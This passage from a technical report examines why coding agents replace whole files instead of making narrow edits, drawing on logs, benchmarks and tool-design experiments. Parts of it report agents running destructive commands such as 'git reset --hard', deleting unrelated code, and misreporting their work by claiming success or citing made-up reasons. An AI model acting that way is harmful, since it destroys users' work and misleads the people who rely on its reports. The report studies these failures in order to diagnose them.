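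Other figures in the analysis are hard to reconcile. The 1,160 edits were 7.1% of the tool calls in the first period, so the total was about 16,000. But the reported total for all of January and February is only 1,595 model requests. That would mean more than ten tool calls per request, while the Claude Code sessions in TraceLab average about one. According to the analysis, its January request data is incomplete, and the February data probably is too. The two-week baseline also contains only about 7% of all the tool calls.

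### Anthropic's reply and what the logs show about cause

Vanik attributes the change to reduced thinking, the reasoning text that the model produces before it acts, and links the decline to an update that removed this text from the logs in early March. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied on the issue and reposted his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that the update hid the thinking from the user without reducing it, and that a model analysing the logs might wrongly conclude from the missing text that no thinking had taken place.

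That objection doesn't affect the write share, which comes from tool calls. It also doesn't explain why the estimated length of the thinking had already fallen by 67% in late February, when the logs still contained the text. Cherny pointed to two deliberate changes to explain that drop. From 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let the model decide how long to think. On 3 March it lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, to medium. He advised users who wanted more thinking to raise the setting.

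Later in April, the company published a fuller account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- The lower effort setting, which the post dates to 4 March. Anthropic called it the wrong tradeoff and reversed it on 7 April.
- A bug introduced on 26 March. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which led to forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
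- A system prompt instruction of 16 April that limited the length of the model's messages. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The post confirms that users had noticed a real decline and that the company's own tests at first failed to reproduce it. It does not mention whole-file writes, and the "odd tool choices" could be any kind.

The timing of these changes limits what they can explain. The length instruction came after Vanik's logs end, and the bug came after the write share had reached 10.0%. The lower effort setting could have contributed to that share, but reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic changed the setting. The decision to let the model set its own thinking time came a week before that low point, but reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last days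 of January to 6.3 in the week of 2 February.

The published figures include no write share for 13 February to 7 March, so readers cannot tell from the text whether the rise began before or after the effort setting changed. The logs also end six days before Anthropic reversed that change, so they cannot be used to check whether the share fell again.

The analysis is good evidence that one engineer's agents edited more files without reading them first, and that they used the write tool more often relative to the edit tool. It can't identify the cause, because the model, its settings and the engineer's workload all changed within the same few weeks. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the agent the same tasks several times and change one setting at a time. The use of Claude for the analysis is a smaller problem. If the text included the counting code and defined its terms,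 other people could check the numbers.

### Reviews of whole sessions

Learning why an agent replaced a file requires reading the session, not just calculating its write share, and sessions are long. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to read and judge them. They built 16 Java programming tasks, mostly from interviews with programmers about their recent work, and ran each task with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user, producing 32 sessions for each agent. GPT-5.4 reviewed every session from five angles, including tool use, and the reviews for each agent were then condensed into a report.

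The paper includes the full report for one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ran in a harness made by the researchers' company, Explyt. This pairing ranked 12th of the 17 combinations of model and harness. The judge found unstable editing in 11 of the 32 sessions and avoidable shell use in 15.

Unstable editing here means that the agent sent old text that no longer matched the file, edited the wrong file, or made bulk replacements that corrupted the code. In some sessions, the agent got stuck in a loop of failed edits and tried to recover with `sed -i` or `git reset --hard`, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files. Whole-file writes have no category of their own.

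The shell finding also covers more than the shell changes counted in a write share. Many of the examples are `grep` and `cat` commands where the agent could have used its search and read tools, and others are repeated checks after a step had already succeeded. These calls waste time but don't change files, so a tester can't add those 15 sessions to a count of file changes.

Both counts depend on the judge. Podivilov and colleagues compared model judges with people only in small informal trials and have not published a study of how often the two agree. In a separate comparison of two agents, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same sessions. The models picked different winners in 23% of cases, usually because each preferred the agent built on its own model family. The condensed report also cites only nine specific sessions for its count of 11, and 13 for its count of 15.

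Reviews like these are most useful for deciding which sessions to open. The same report also includes failure counts, which are firmer because they don't depend on a judge. Of the agent's 194 edit calls, 41 (21%) failed, while all 243 of its file reads succeeded.

### Measuring the size of a change

An edit can be as overbroad as a write, but the write share doesn't detect such edits. To find them, a tester has to measure how much text each call replaced and how much of the file changed.

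The usual tool for the second measurement is a diff between the file before the change and the file after it, which gives the numbers of lines removed and added. If the tester knows the smallest fix that would have worked, subtracting its size gives the excess. In the twelve-line `client.py`, raising the timeout and the number of retries takes two removed lines and two added ones, or four changed lines in all. Here are four possible calls:

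| Call | Old lines in the call's range | Lines removed | Lines added | Excess over the smallest fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `edit` on the two settings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `edit` on all twelve lines, copied correctly | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `write` that loses the last line | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `edit` that also rewrites `fetch` in seven new lines | 10 | 9 | 9 | 14 |

The largest excess comes from an edit call that changes 18 lines when four would be enough. A count by tool name would still list it as an ordinary edit.

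In the second call, the model sent the whole file through the edit tool and happened to copy it correctly. The diff therefore looks the same as for the narrow edit, and only the call's arguments show how many lines the model could have damaged. The third call has an excess of only one line, but it did more harm than the second because that line raised the error when all attempts failed. Without it, the function returns nothing and the program continues as if the request had succeeded.

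The smallest fix is usually unknown in real sessions, so the number of removed lines is the best substitute. It works especially well when the task only adds something, because the expected number is then close to zero. In the Makefile case, the user expected only additions, so an alert for removed lines would have caught the loss whichever tool the agent used.

In work published in 2026, researchers at the National University of Singapore created bugs themselves so that they would know the smallest fix for each one. They took correct solutions to 400 programming problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and made a small, controlled change to the structure of each solution. If a change turns `<` into `<=`, for example, the smallest fix is to delete the `=`. They then asked models to repair the code and measured over-editing, which means rewriting more code than the repair needs.

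The main measure builds on the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The excess is the part of that distance beyond the known fix. Over-editing was common even among strong models such as GPT-5.5, and models that repaired most of the bugs could still make unnecessarily large changes. Tests that only check whether the program works will not detect over-editing.

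Instructing the models to preserve the original code reduced the average excess in their changes from 0.195 to 0.131, or by about a third. It also raised the share of bugs they fixed at the first attempt by 2.3 percentage points.

These were isolated repair problems, so the results show how much code models rewrite, not which file tool an agent would choose in a long session. Developers report different experiences with complete products. In the April 2026 Hacker News discussion *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, Simon Willison wrote that he had not seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. Another developer wrote that when asked to prepare a website for translation, Codex also rewrote the text and layout of every page. A third complained that agents edit too little, adding an awkward workaround in one file to avoid an easy repair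 in another, so a small diff does not prove that a change is good.

A team with its own logs can use these measures to extend the list of changes that someone should read. In the invented log, that list starts with the 15 writes to existing files and the three shell commands that replaced a whole file. The script can then add every edit whose old text made up more than half of the file at the time of the edit. If five of the 120 edits meet that condition, the reviewer has 23 changes to read instead of 150. A limit on removed lines would also add any narrower edits that deleted a whole function.

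## Why agents choose the whole-file write

Session records can show that an agent replaced a file, but they rarely show why. Developers and researchers have proposed five causes:

1. Targeted edits fail, and the agent falls back on another method.
2. The model learned a different edit tool in training from the one the harness offers.
3. The model has read only part of the file, or the file has changed since.
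4. A complete file is easier to generate than an exact match.
5. The request sounds like a call to start afresh.

Several of these causes can act in the same session. For instance, an agent unfamiliar with the edit tool may make edits that fail, then fall back to writing the whole file. Separating the causes is still useful because each needs a different fix. A clearer error message won't help an agent that rewrites the file before trying an edit.

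### Failed edits

An edit usually fails because the old text does not match the file, appears in it more than once, or has changed since the agent read it. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* explains that repeated text is a problem because the model may be working on one function, but the harness receives only the text to replace.

Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that about 13% of string replacements failed in a commercial agent for JetBrains code editors, while file reads and searches failed less than 1% of the time. In 77% of the failed replacements, the text to be replaced was not in the file.

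Some failures came from a change the model could not see. JetBrains editors delete spaces at the ends of lines when they save a file, and Claude models often put spaces on otherwise blank lines. After a save, the file no longer matched what the model had written. The failure rate dropped to 8% when Sweep began removing those spaces before inserting the code, so this mismatch probably caused more than a third of the failures.

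An invented session with `client.py` shows how such a mismatch can end in an overwrite:

1. The agent adds a function called `fetch_json`. One of its blank lines contains four spaces.
2. The developer's editor saves the file and deletes the four spaces. The agent gets no notice of this.
3. The user asks for a change to the function. The agent quotes the old text from its own earlier call, spaces included, and gets an error because that text is not in the file.
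4. The agent tries a longer passage. It includes the same blank line, so the edit fails again.
5. The agent sends a write call with the complete file. A write has no old text to match, so it succeeds.

In the last step, the agent takes the file's contents from its conversation, so the write can also cause a lost update. Reading the file again after the first error would have solved the problem. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark based on real developer sessions, describes a GPT-5.5 run that recovered this way.

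In the best records of fallback in real runs, agents turn to shell commands rather than write calls after an edit fails. *Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) examines public records of Pi, an open-source coding agent, on 500 GitHub issues. The runs came from a test of PAUSE, a system that holds an agent's first edit request and inserts a plan. PAUSE never stepped in during 239 runs, and 136 of those changed an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, an edit call to one of the changed files returned an error. In 90 of those 128, the agent then ran a shell command that appears to write to the same file.

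On the issue django-12308, for example, three edit calls to `utils.py` returned the same error. The agent then ran two `sed -i` commands on the file, neither of which reported a problem. The final set of changes includes `utils.py`, but we can't tell from the records which command changed it.

The records are better evidence of what agents do after a failure than of how often failures happen. PAUSE reacts to edit requests, so the runs in which it stayed inactive are mostly those in which no valid edit request reached it, and 128 out of 136 is therefore not a normal failure rate.

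Users have also reported whole-file rewrites. *Why are the edit tools so flaky?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, includes the agent message "Let's recreate the full script". A later post describes an agent that used shell commands to add lines to a script it could not edit directly.

Sometimes the edit tool is faulty, and an agent would have good reason to avoid it. *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes edits to Japanese text that landed outside the requested lines and split a character in two. The user switched to a Python script for those files.

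Agents can also respond to a failed edit by giving up. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) injected temporary tool errors into agents' runs. In one condition with 816 runs, agents escalated the problem and left an empty patch in ten, and in all ten the edit tool had failed first. One model, Terra, did this in nine of the 15 runs in which the edit tool failed first and in none of the 87 in which the shell failed first. The agents' earlier actions affected which tool failed first, so the comparison does not prove that the edit tool caused the difference. Four of the runs that continued retried the edit tool, and all four produced a patch.

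Written advice can encourage agents to fall back on whole-file writes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) advises agents to change strategy as soon as an edit fails the same way again or changes nothing. This avoids loops of failed calls, but an agent could follow the advice by rewriting the whole file.

### Two experiments on the edit tool

For *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), security researcher Can Bölük measured how much the edit tool affects an agent's results. He took random files from React and put a small bug in each, such as a swapped operator or a missing guard clause. The agent received a plain English description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. Bölük then compared the agent's file with the original.

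He ran 180 tasks three times each with 16 models and three versions of the edit tool. The first used Codex's patch format, and the second replaced old text with new text. The third, his own "hashline" format, labels every line the model reads with its line number and a short code computed from its contents. The model can then use these labels to specify which lines to change, without repeating the old text.

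The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 gained the most from switching formats. It succeeded on 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. Models that already did well gained much less. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, which Bölük reports is 5.0 points better than with Google's own method.

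The jump from 6.7% mostly shows how badly patches suited that model. Most products other than Codex use find-and-replace, and hashline only matched that format or did somewhat better for most models.

The result also shows that agents don't automatically recover from failed edits by rewriting the file. The write tool was available throughout, so if Grok Code Fast 1 had regularly used it to make correct rewrites, its score with patches would have been much higher. Bölük does not report how often the models used the write tool, so it is unclear whether Grok seldom tried to rewrite files or its rewrites were wrong.

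In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin repeated the comparison with three models and three languages. Each cell in the table gives the share of 20 tasks solved with find-and-replace, followed by the share solved with hashline.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 70% | 80% / 85% | 95% / 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% / 85% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 90% |
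| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% / 50% | 75% / 70% | 45% / 55% |

There is no clear winner. Each model attempted each task once, so a five-point difference is a single task, and only two of the differences, both in Python, are larger than two tasks. According to nwyin, much of Bölük's result may come from a language server, a program that reports problems such as type errors while code is being written. A model can use those reports to correct a bad edit. Neither developer ran the same tasks with and without a language server, so this explanation is untested.

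In the follow-up, 20 of 134 find-and-replace edits failed (15%). About 11 quoted text that was nowhere in the file, about eight included line numbers in the text to be replaced, and one had a stray space. The harness had a looser matching method for small differences in spacing, but it never helped. Sweep's spacing problem came from an editor that reformatted files between edits, which may explain the difference.

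The scores also imply that the models solved 143 tasks with find-and-replace, although the records contain only 114 successful edits. Unless the records cover only some of the runs, the models must have solved at least 29 tasks without the edit tool.

These results suggest that about one in seven find-and-replace edits fails, and that about half of patches fail for some models unused to the format. At a 13% failure rate, a session with ten edits has a 75% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. Agents therefore have many occasions to fall back on a whole-file write, but fallback can't explain every rewrite. In the invented log of 200 file changes, the 120 successful edits would come with about 18 failed ones. These failures could account for all 15 writes to existing files only if nearly every one led to a rewrite.

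### Training on a different tool

Training rewards a model for tool calls that work in the training harness, so the model becomes more likely to make calls in that format. If another harness has an edit tool with different argument names or structure, the model may still produce something close to the old format. The harness then rejects the call, which starts the fallback to a whole-file write. The model may also avoid the edit tool from the start and use the write tool, which takes a path and contents in most harnesses, but this is conjecture.

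Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that a model can use either patches or string replacement, but it uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes with the format it wasn't trained on. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. Heule and Katz publish no figures, but Bölük's failure rates for patches from Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 fit their account.

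The most detailed case is in Ronacher's *Better Models* (2026). Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique`, and Pi rejected the calls. Older Claude models did not add such fields. In the rejected calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte.

A simple request in a new session never triggered the fault, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when continuing one user's long session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, which appears to stop the model from generating fields outside the schema, eliminated the fault.

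Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler list of arguments, and the program silently drops fields it doesn't recognise, so training there would not discourage models from adding extra fields. He presents this as a hypothesis because outsiders can't see how Anthropic trains its models. Varun's records of Pi show a related error in 125 of the 136 runs, where the model sent plain text instead of the structured object the tool expected. Such errors may come as much from a complicated schema as from unfamiliarity.

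Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, directly compared the effects of training and harness by training Qwen3-8B further on sessions from four harnesses. The model's mix of searches, edits, tests and other actions changed little with the extra training, but much more when the same model ran in a different harness. This shows that an agent's habits depend on the tools around it. It is weaker evidence of how a company's main training shapes a model, because the extra training was modest and the starting model had already learned from examples of tool use.

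A post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode Intelligence Chat Agent Changes Overwrite Entire File*, may illustrate the same mismatch. The user ran a version of Qwen 3.6 of about 17 GB locally with Xcode's built-in chat agent. The agent had worked acceptably a couple of months earlier, but now it often replaced an entire source file with only the proposed change. This is worse than an ordinary rewrite because the rest of the code is lost.

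An Apple engineer answered that the chat agent had barely changed while the industry had moved on to more sophisticated agents. On this account, newer models are suited to more elaborate tools than the chat agent provides. The engineer recommended Codex or an open-source agent that connects to Xcode through ACP, a protocol for linking agents to code editors.

The post does not prove this explanation. It doesn't show the tool calls, and the user may have had a different model or version when the agent worked. The model is fairly small, and small models tend to be worse at exact edits whatever the tool. The user tried another agent, but it failed on the second message of every session, so there was no useful comparison.

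### A partial or outdated view of the file

Many read tools return a limited number of lines at a time. If an agent reads the first 200 lines of a 400-line file and writes them back with one change, the call succeeds but deletes the other 200 lines. A harness that shortens long conversations can cause the same loss by replacing a file's text with a summary. The model can then no longer quote the file exactly, so it either guesses the old text and the edit fails, or it writes a new version from what remains in the conversation.

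One RealClawBench task asked for a small change to `lark_auth.py`, a file that handles logins. Some agents tried to repair the file after reading only part of it, or from a truncated copy, and lost core functions such as `device_flow_authorize`. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests how agents handle an outdated view of the code. It changes the code during the session, as a user might, and records whether the change survives in the final version.

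In Vanik's logs, whole-file writes became more common, and so did edits to files the agent had not recently read, but the two trends may have separate causes. This evidence better explains how rewrites lose code than why agents choose to rewrite, because an agent that had seen only part of a file could still have made a narrow edit to that part.

### Exact matches are harder to generate

A find-and-replace edit has to match the old text, while a complete file does not. Cheng and colleagues express the difference formally. They define an edit format as a pair of functions: `Diff` turns the old code C and the new code C′ into an edit, and `Patch` applies that edit to the old code, so that

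Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

When the model outputs the complete file, `Diff(C, C′)` is the new code, C′, and `Patch` returns it unchanged. The harness can therefore apply the output even if the new code contains mistakes.

However, the ease of a rewrite can affect a model's choice only if training makes rewrites more likely, because the model does not weigh up the effort before each call. This could happen if failed edits reduce the model's reward and long output does not. Zhang and colleagues trained their small Editor under roughly those conditions. The version that could choose its format started with lower scores than the version limited to find-and-replace, then overtook it. The researchers attribute this to the model learning when a rewrite works better. Whether the same thing happened in the training of large commercial models is conjecture.

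If this cause matters, it should affect weak models most. The JetBrains benchmark fits that prediction, since the gap between whole-file writes and edits was widest for the weakest model and almost absent for GPT-4.1. Rewrites should also be more common in short files. Bölük cites a finding from Cursor that complete rewrites did better than diff-style edits in files under 400 lines.

### Requests that suggest a fresh start

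Words such as "clean up", "modernise" or "redo" can refer to a few lines or to the whole file. The model has to interpret the request before it chooses a tool, and the broader reading naturally leads to a whole-file write.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) shows that the wording of a request affects the size of a change. The study's basic request ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, and unnecessary changes decreased in all 50 combinations of model and settings. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159.

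Most of the average excess remained even with the extra instruction, so wording explains only part of it. The models had no file tools, so the link between larger changes and more whole-file writes is inferred.

Agents also delete code after clear, specific requests. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, a user on Google's developer forum reports that when they asked for a few added lines or a change to one function, the agent returned diffs that removed large unrelated sections. If the description is accurate, the wording of the requests did not cause those deletions.

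### Telling the causes apart

For each cause, the table lists a sign to look for in a log, a change that should make rewrites less frequent if that cause is present, and the current evidence.

| Cause | Sign in the log | Change to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed edits | An edit to the same file fails shortly before the write | Remove the failed call from the conversation | Logs of fallback, mostly to the shell, and one experiment with injected errors |
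| Different tool in training | Calls have invented or badly formed arguments, with some models only | Offer the edit format the model knows | Experiments on failed edits; conjecture about training |
| Partial or outdated view | The lost lines are ones the model never read, or that changed later | Show the model the whole current file | Case reports and logs |
| Exact match harder to generate | The first change is a write, with the whole file in view | Put the same change in a longer file | Experiments on isolated editing tasks; conjecture about agents |
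| Wording of the request | The write follows a vague or sweeping request | Name the lines to change and ask to keep the rest | Experiment on the size of changes; conjecture about tool choice |

The signs are not conclusive. Heule and Katz write that errors stay in the conversation and make later decisions worse, so a failed edit to one file might lead an agent to rewrite another. A log would then show a write with no earlier failed edit to the same file.

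The changes in the third column are a better test. A tester can restore a session to the decision point, make one change and sample the next call many times. Ronacher used this method to study malformed edits, first removing the earlier reasoning and then turning on strict mode. None of the experiments described here used it to count whole-file writes, so the share that each cause explains is still unknown.

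### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A developer who finds that an agent has overwritten a file may ask it why. The model generates its answer from the conversation, as it does any other text. The conversation contains the tool calls and their results, but no record of the computation that made one call more likely than another. If an edit failed earlier in the session, "the edit tool was unreliable" is a plausible answer whether or not the failure affected the choice.

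Agents can be wrong about facts that are easy to check. The agent in the Xcode post sometimes claimed that it lacked permission to change a file, although the user had switched on automatic changes. In *Gemini 3 Pro constantly failing to edit files*, a user saw notices of malformed edits while the agent reported that the task had succeeded. In the Makefile case, the agent described the removed commands as deprecated in its commit message, although the user says they all still worked.

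Text that the model writes before a call is somewhat more useful because it can influence the call. A line such as "Let's recreate the full script" shows that the agent was about to rewrite the file, but not whether a failed edit, the length of the script or the wording of the request led to that decision. An explanation is best treated as a guess to test. If the agent gives a failed edit as its reason, the tester can check the log for one, remove it from the context and sample the call again. If the agent still rewrites the file just as often, the failed edit was not the reason.

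## How the design of the tools changes the choice

Most developers of coding agents cannot retrain the model, but they control the list of tools it reads before each call. Without changing the system prompt, they can change the number of tools, their names, descriptions and schemas, and their order. For example, a harness can offer whole-file writes and targeted edits as two tools or as two modes of one tool. The write tool's description can omit existing files or include an instruction to use the edit tool for them. The edit tool's schema can require two strings or a list of objects.

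Experiments on tools other than file tools show that descriptions, schemas and order can each change which tool a model picks. There is less evidence on write and edit tools.

### Zed's split of one tool into two

Until May 2026, the agent in the code editor Zed had a single tool for writing and editing files, called `edit_file`. Fenner and Brandt, in *agent*, a commit to Zed's code, then replaced it with two. In the old format, the timeout change in `client.py` looks like this:

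```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "project/client.py",
    "mode": "edit",
    "edits": [
      {
        "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30\nRETRIES = 3",
        "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60\nRETRIES = 5"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

To replace the whole file, the model set `mode` to `write` and sent a `content` field instead of `edits`. The schema required only `path` and `mode`, and the rule matching fields to modes appeared only in the argument descriptions. With two modes and two optional fields, a call could take eight forms, only two of which had exactly the right field for the mode. A model could therefore pick the right mode and still send the wrong field.

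According to Fenner and Brandt, the tool was split because models, especially older ones, struggled to pair each mode with its field. The new tools have no mode, and each requires both of its arguments.

| | Old `edit_file` | New `edit_file` | New `write_file` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Create a file or edit an existing one | Apply edits to an existing file | Create a file or overwrite one with completely new contents |
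| Required arguments | `path`, `mode` | `path`, `edits` | `path`, `content` |
| Optional arguments | `content`, `edits` | None | None |
| Guidance on the choice | Prefer editing if the file exists or the model has just created it | Use `write_file` to create or overwrite a file | Prefer `edit_file` for granular edits to an existing file |

Each new description points to the other tool, so the model finds the alternative whichever one it starts with. The old text favoured edits for any existing file, but the new text favours them for "granular" changes and reserves writes for "completely new contents", so a change to a third of a long file fits neither description well.

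According to the commit message, which gives no figure, the split seems to improve evaluation scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly. The split changed the number of tools, their schemas and their guidance together, so the improvement could come from any of these. The scores could also have risen because the model sent fewer malformed calls, even if it chose to rewrite files just as often. The commit adds two tests for the new tool, both on tasks where a write is right, so neither can detect an unwanted rewrite.

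The split is more certain to help anyone who counts tool calls, because a script can now tell a write from an edit without checking the `mode` field.

Before the split, Zed's edit tool already allowed small differences in spacing between the old text and the file, and it appears to have accepted a list of edits that arrived as plain text. These features should prevent some failed edits, because spacing differences and lists sent as plain text both caused failures in the agents described earlier.

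### What other agents offer

Two 2026 studies of source code show that the number of tools varies widely between coding agents. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the July versions of eleven agents, which range from mini-swe-agent, with only a shell, to Claude Code, with 43 tools. In Rombaut's sample, the number ranges from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools.

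Rombaut found that every agent that lets the model choose its own calls can read, search, edit and execute code. Their builders therefore differ mainly in how they divide these functions into tools and how they describe those tools.

An agent with more tools doesn't necessarily solve more tasks. Mini-swe-agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of agents with far more code, although Barbaste and colleagues caution that the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Without file tools, the model still chooses between a small edit and a full rewrite, but it does so inside a shell command, where the choice is harder to count.

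Some builders adapt the agent to the model. Aider has 13 formats, including whole-file output and several kinds of diff, and its code picks one based on the model in use. Aider's developers therefore largely choose between writes and edits in advance, once for each model. OpenCode, another open-source agent, picks one of nine base system prompts based on the model's name, and Cursor gives each model the edit format it was trained on.

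Changing a tool can also change the system prompt. In Pi, each tool adds lines of guidance to the prompt, so removing a tool also removes its guidance. A builder who tests a new tool set in such an agent has to check whether the prompt has changed too.

A tool's description can also be wrong. OpenCode's edit description warns that an edit will fail if the model has not read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks reads. The warning may still encourage the model to read first, but it doesn't block the edit if the model ignores it. A tester who trusts the description will wrongly expect an error.

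### An edit tool that works on named functions

*CodeStruct* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of edit tool, `editCode`. The model names a function, method or class and sends the replacement code. To change the error message in `client.py`, for example, it would name `fetch` and send a new version of that function. The tool finds the function in a syntax tree (a map of the program's structure), adjusts the indentation and rejects any result that is not valid code.

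When a tool lets the model name the part of the code to replace, the model doesn't have to quote the old text, so it can't miscopy it. The replacement is also confined to the named part, which limits the damage from a bad edit, although a model can still change too much by replacing a whole class to fix one line.

A companion tool, `readCode`, retrieves code by name in the same way. The researchers compared both tools with ordinary text tools on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, then removed each tool in turn:

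| Configuration | GPT-5-mini: issues resolved | GPT-5-mini: cost | Qwen3-32B: issues resolved | Qwen3-32B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text tools | 60.4% | $150.97 | 14.8% | $55.64 |
| Both new tools | 62.0% | $101.83 | 16.0% | $45.93 |
| Without `editCode` | 60.6% | $141.22 | 12.8% | $44.25 |
| Without `readCode` | 56.8% | $109.46 | 8.2% | $64.58 |

Without `editCode`, GPT-5-mini resolved 1.4 percentage points fewer issues and cost 38.7% more. The difference of seven issues out of 500 could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration reached 1.6 points in the SWE-Edit experiments.

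The rise in cost is harder to dismiss, but it may not apply to other models, since Qwen3-32B cost slightly less without `editCode`. Kim and colleagues attribute GPT-5-mini's extra cost to failed text edits and the calls needed to repair them. Their figures only partly support this. Calls rose by 6% and the output stayed about the same length, while the input grew by 39%, so most of the extra cost came from longer prompts on each call.

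The full system also reduced failed edits for strong models. GPT-5 had 0.85 failed edits per issue with text tools and 0.10 with CodeStruct. For the much smaller GPT-5-nano, the rate rose from 0.91 to 1.09, partly because the model attempted more edits instead of giving up. If failed edits lead agents to rewrite whole files, the new tools should make rewrites less common in strong models. This is an inference, because the paper does not count whole-file writes.

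Removing the read tool also affected how the agent edited. Kim and colleagues examined 60 issues that Qwen3-32B resolved with both `readCode` and `editCode` but not without `readCode`. On these issues, removing `readCode` raised the model's calls to the ordinary text-replacement tool from 314 to 2,456 and its shell calls from 609 to 1,143, even though `editCode` was still available. The sample exaggerates the typical effect because it includes only issues where the agent did worse. Still, a builder who changes one tool should check how often the agent uses the others.

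### Descriptions

CodeStruct changed both what the tools could do and how they were presented to the model. Three other studies kept what the tools did the same and changed only the text around them.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built ten groups of five web services that did the same job, such as weather forecasts or translation. They wrote 100 requests for each group and sent each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. They then measured how far each model's choices were from an even split:

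δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to service i, and K is the number of services. The result is the share of requests that would have to go to a different service to make the split even. With five services, it is 0 if the model uses them equally often and 0.8 if it always picks the same one. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, although every service could handle every request.

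To find out why, the researchers replaced parts of the tools' text with random characters. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their arguments shifted 45% of the choices. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects.

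Praise in a tool's description can also make a model more likely to choose the tool, even when it adds no information. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini a request and two tools, and required them to call one. Some descriptions included praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Wang preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a forecast, raised the share about as much as adding a single superlative.

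The results cover only two small models and are provisional until independent ratings of the phrases are complete. They suggest that praise can sway a model when it has to compare quantities to see that a tool doesn't fit, but not when the mismatch is plain. When a tool did not cover the region or language in the request, neither model picked it, with or without praise. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's choice of that tool from 16% to 51%.

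### Order

When two tools have identical descriptions, their order can determine which one a model picks. In Wang's study, the first tool's share was 72 percentage points higher than the second's, so the models picked it about 86% of the time.

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found similar effects in five models, each from a different company. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, each of the five models picked the first in at least 92% of trials.

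Models don't always prefer the tool listed first, however. In an earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, but in Li and colleagues' order-placing task, it always picked the first when the tools differed only in name or description. A builder therefore can't assume that moving the edit tool to the top of the list will help, even if someone else has tested the same model.

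A clear reason to prefer one tool can outweigh the order in which the tools are listed. In one test, two email tools were almost identical, but only one had a field for copying in another recipient. When the request didn't ask for a copy, the five models picked the first tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five picked the tool with the extra field every time, even when it was listed second.

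### Schemas and names

The main experiment by Li and colleagues compared the parts of a tool's text directly. For each of five tasks, they created versions of a tool that differed only in the name of its server (the service that provides it), its own name, its description or its schema. They then estimated how much each difference affected the choice, separately from position:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

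P(i) is the probability that the model picks tool i. The value xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common form of the name or schema, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. β measures the effect of that difference, and γᵢ measures the effect of the tool's position. For two tools in equally good positions, a β of 1.48 gives the favoured version 81% of the choices, and a β of 3.82 gives it 98%. Those were the median sizes of the clear effects for server names and schemas. The table shows how often each part had a clear effect when the models chose among three tools:

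| Part that differed | Estimates clearly different from zero |
|---|---|
| Schema | 23 of 28 |
| Description | 21 of 30 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 |

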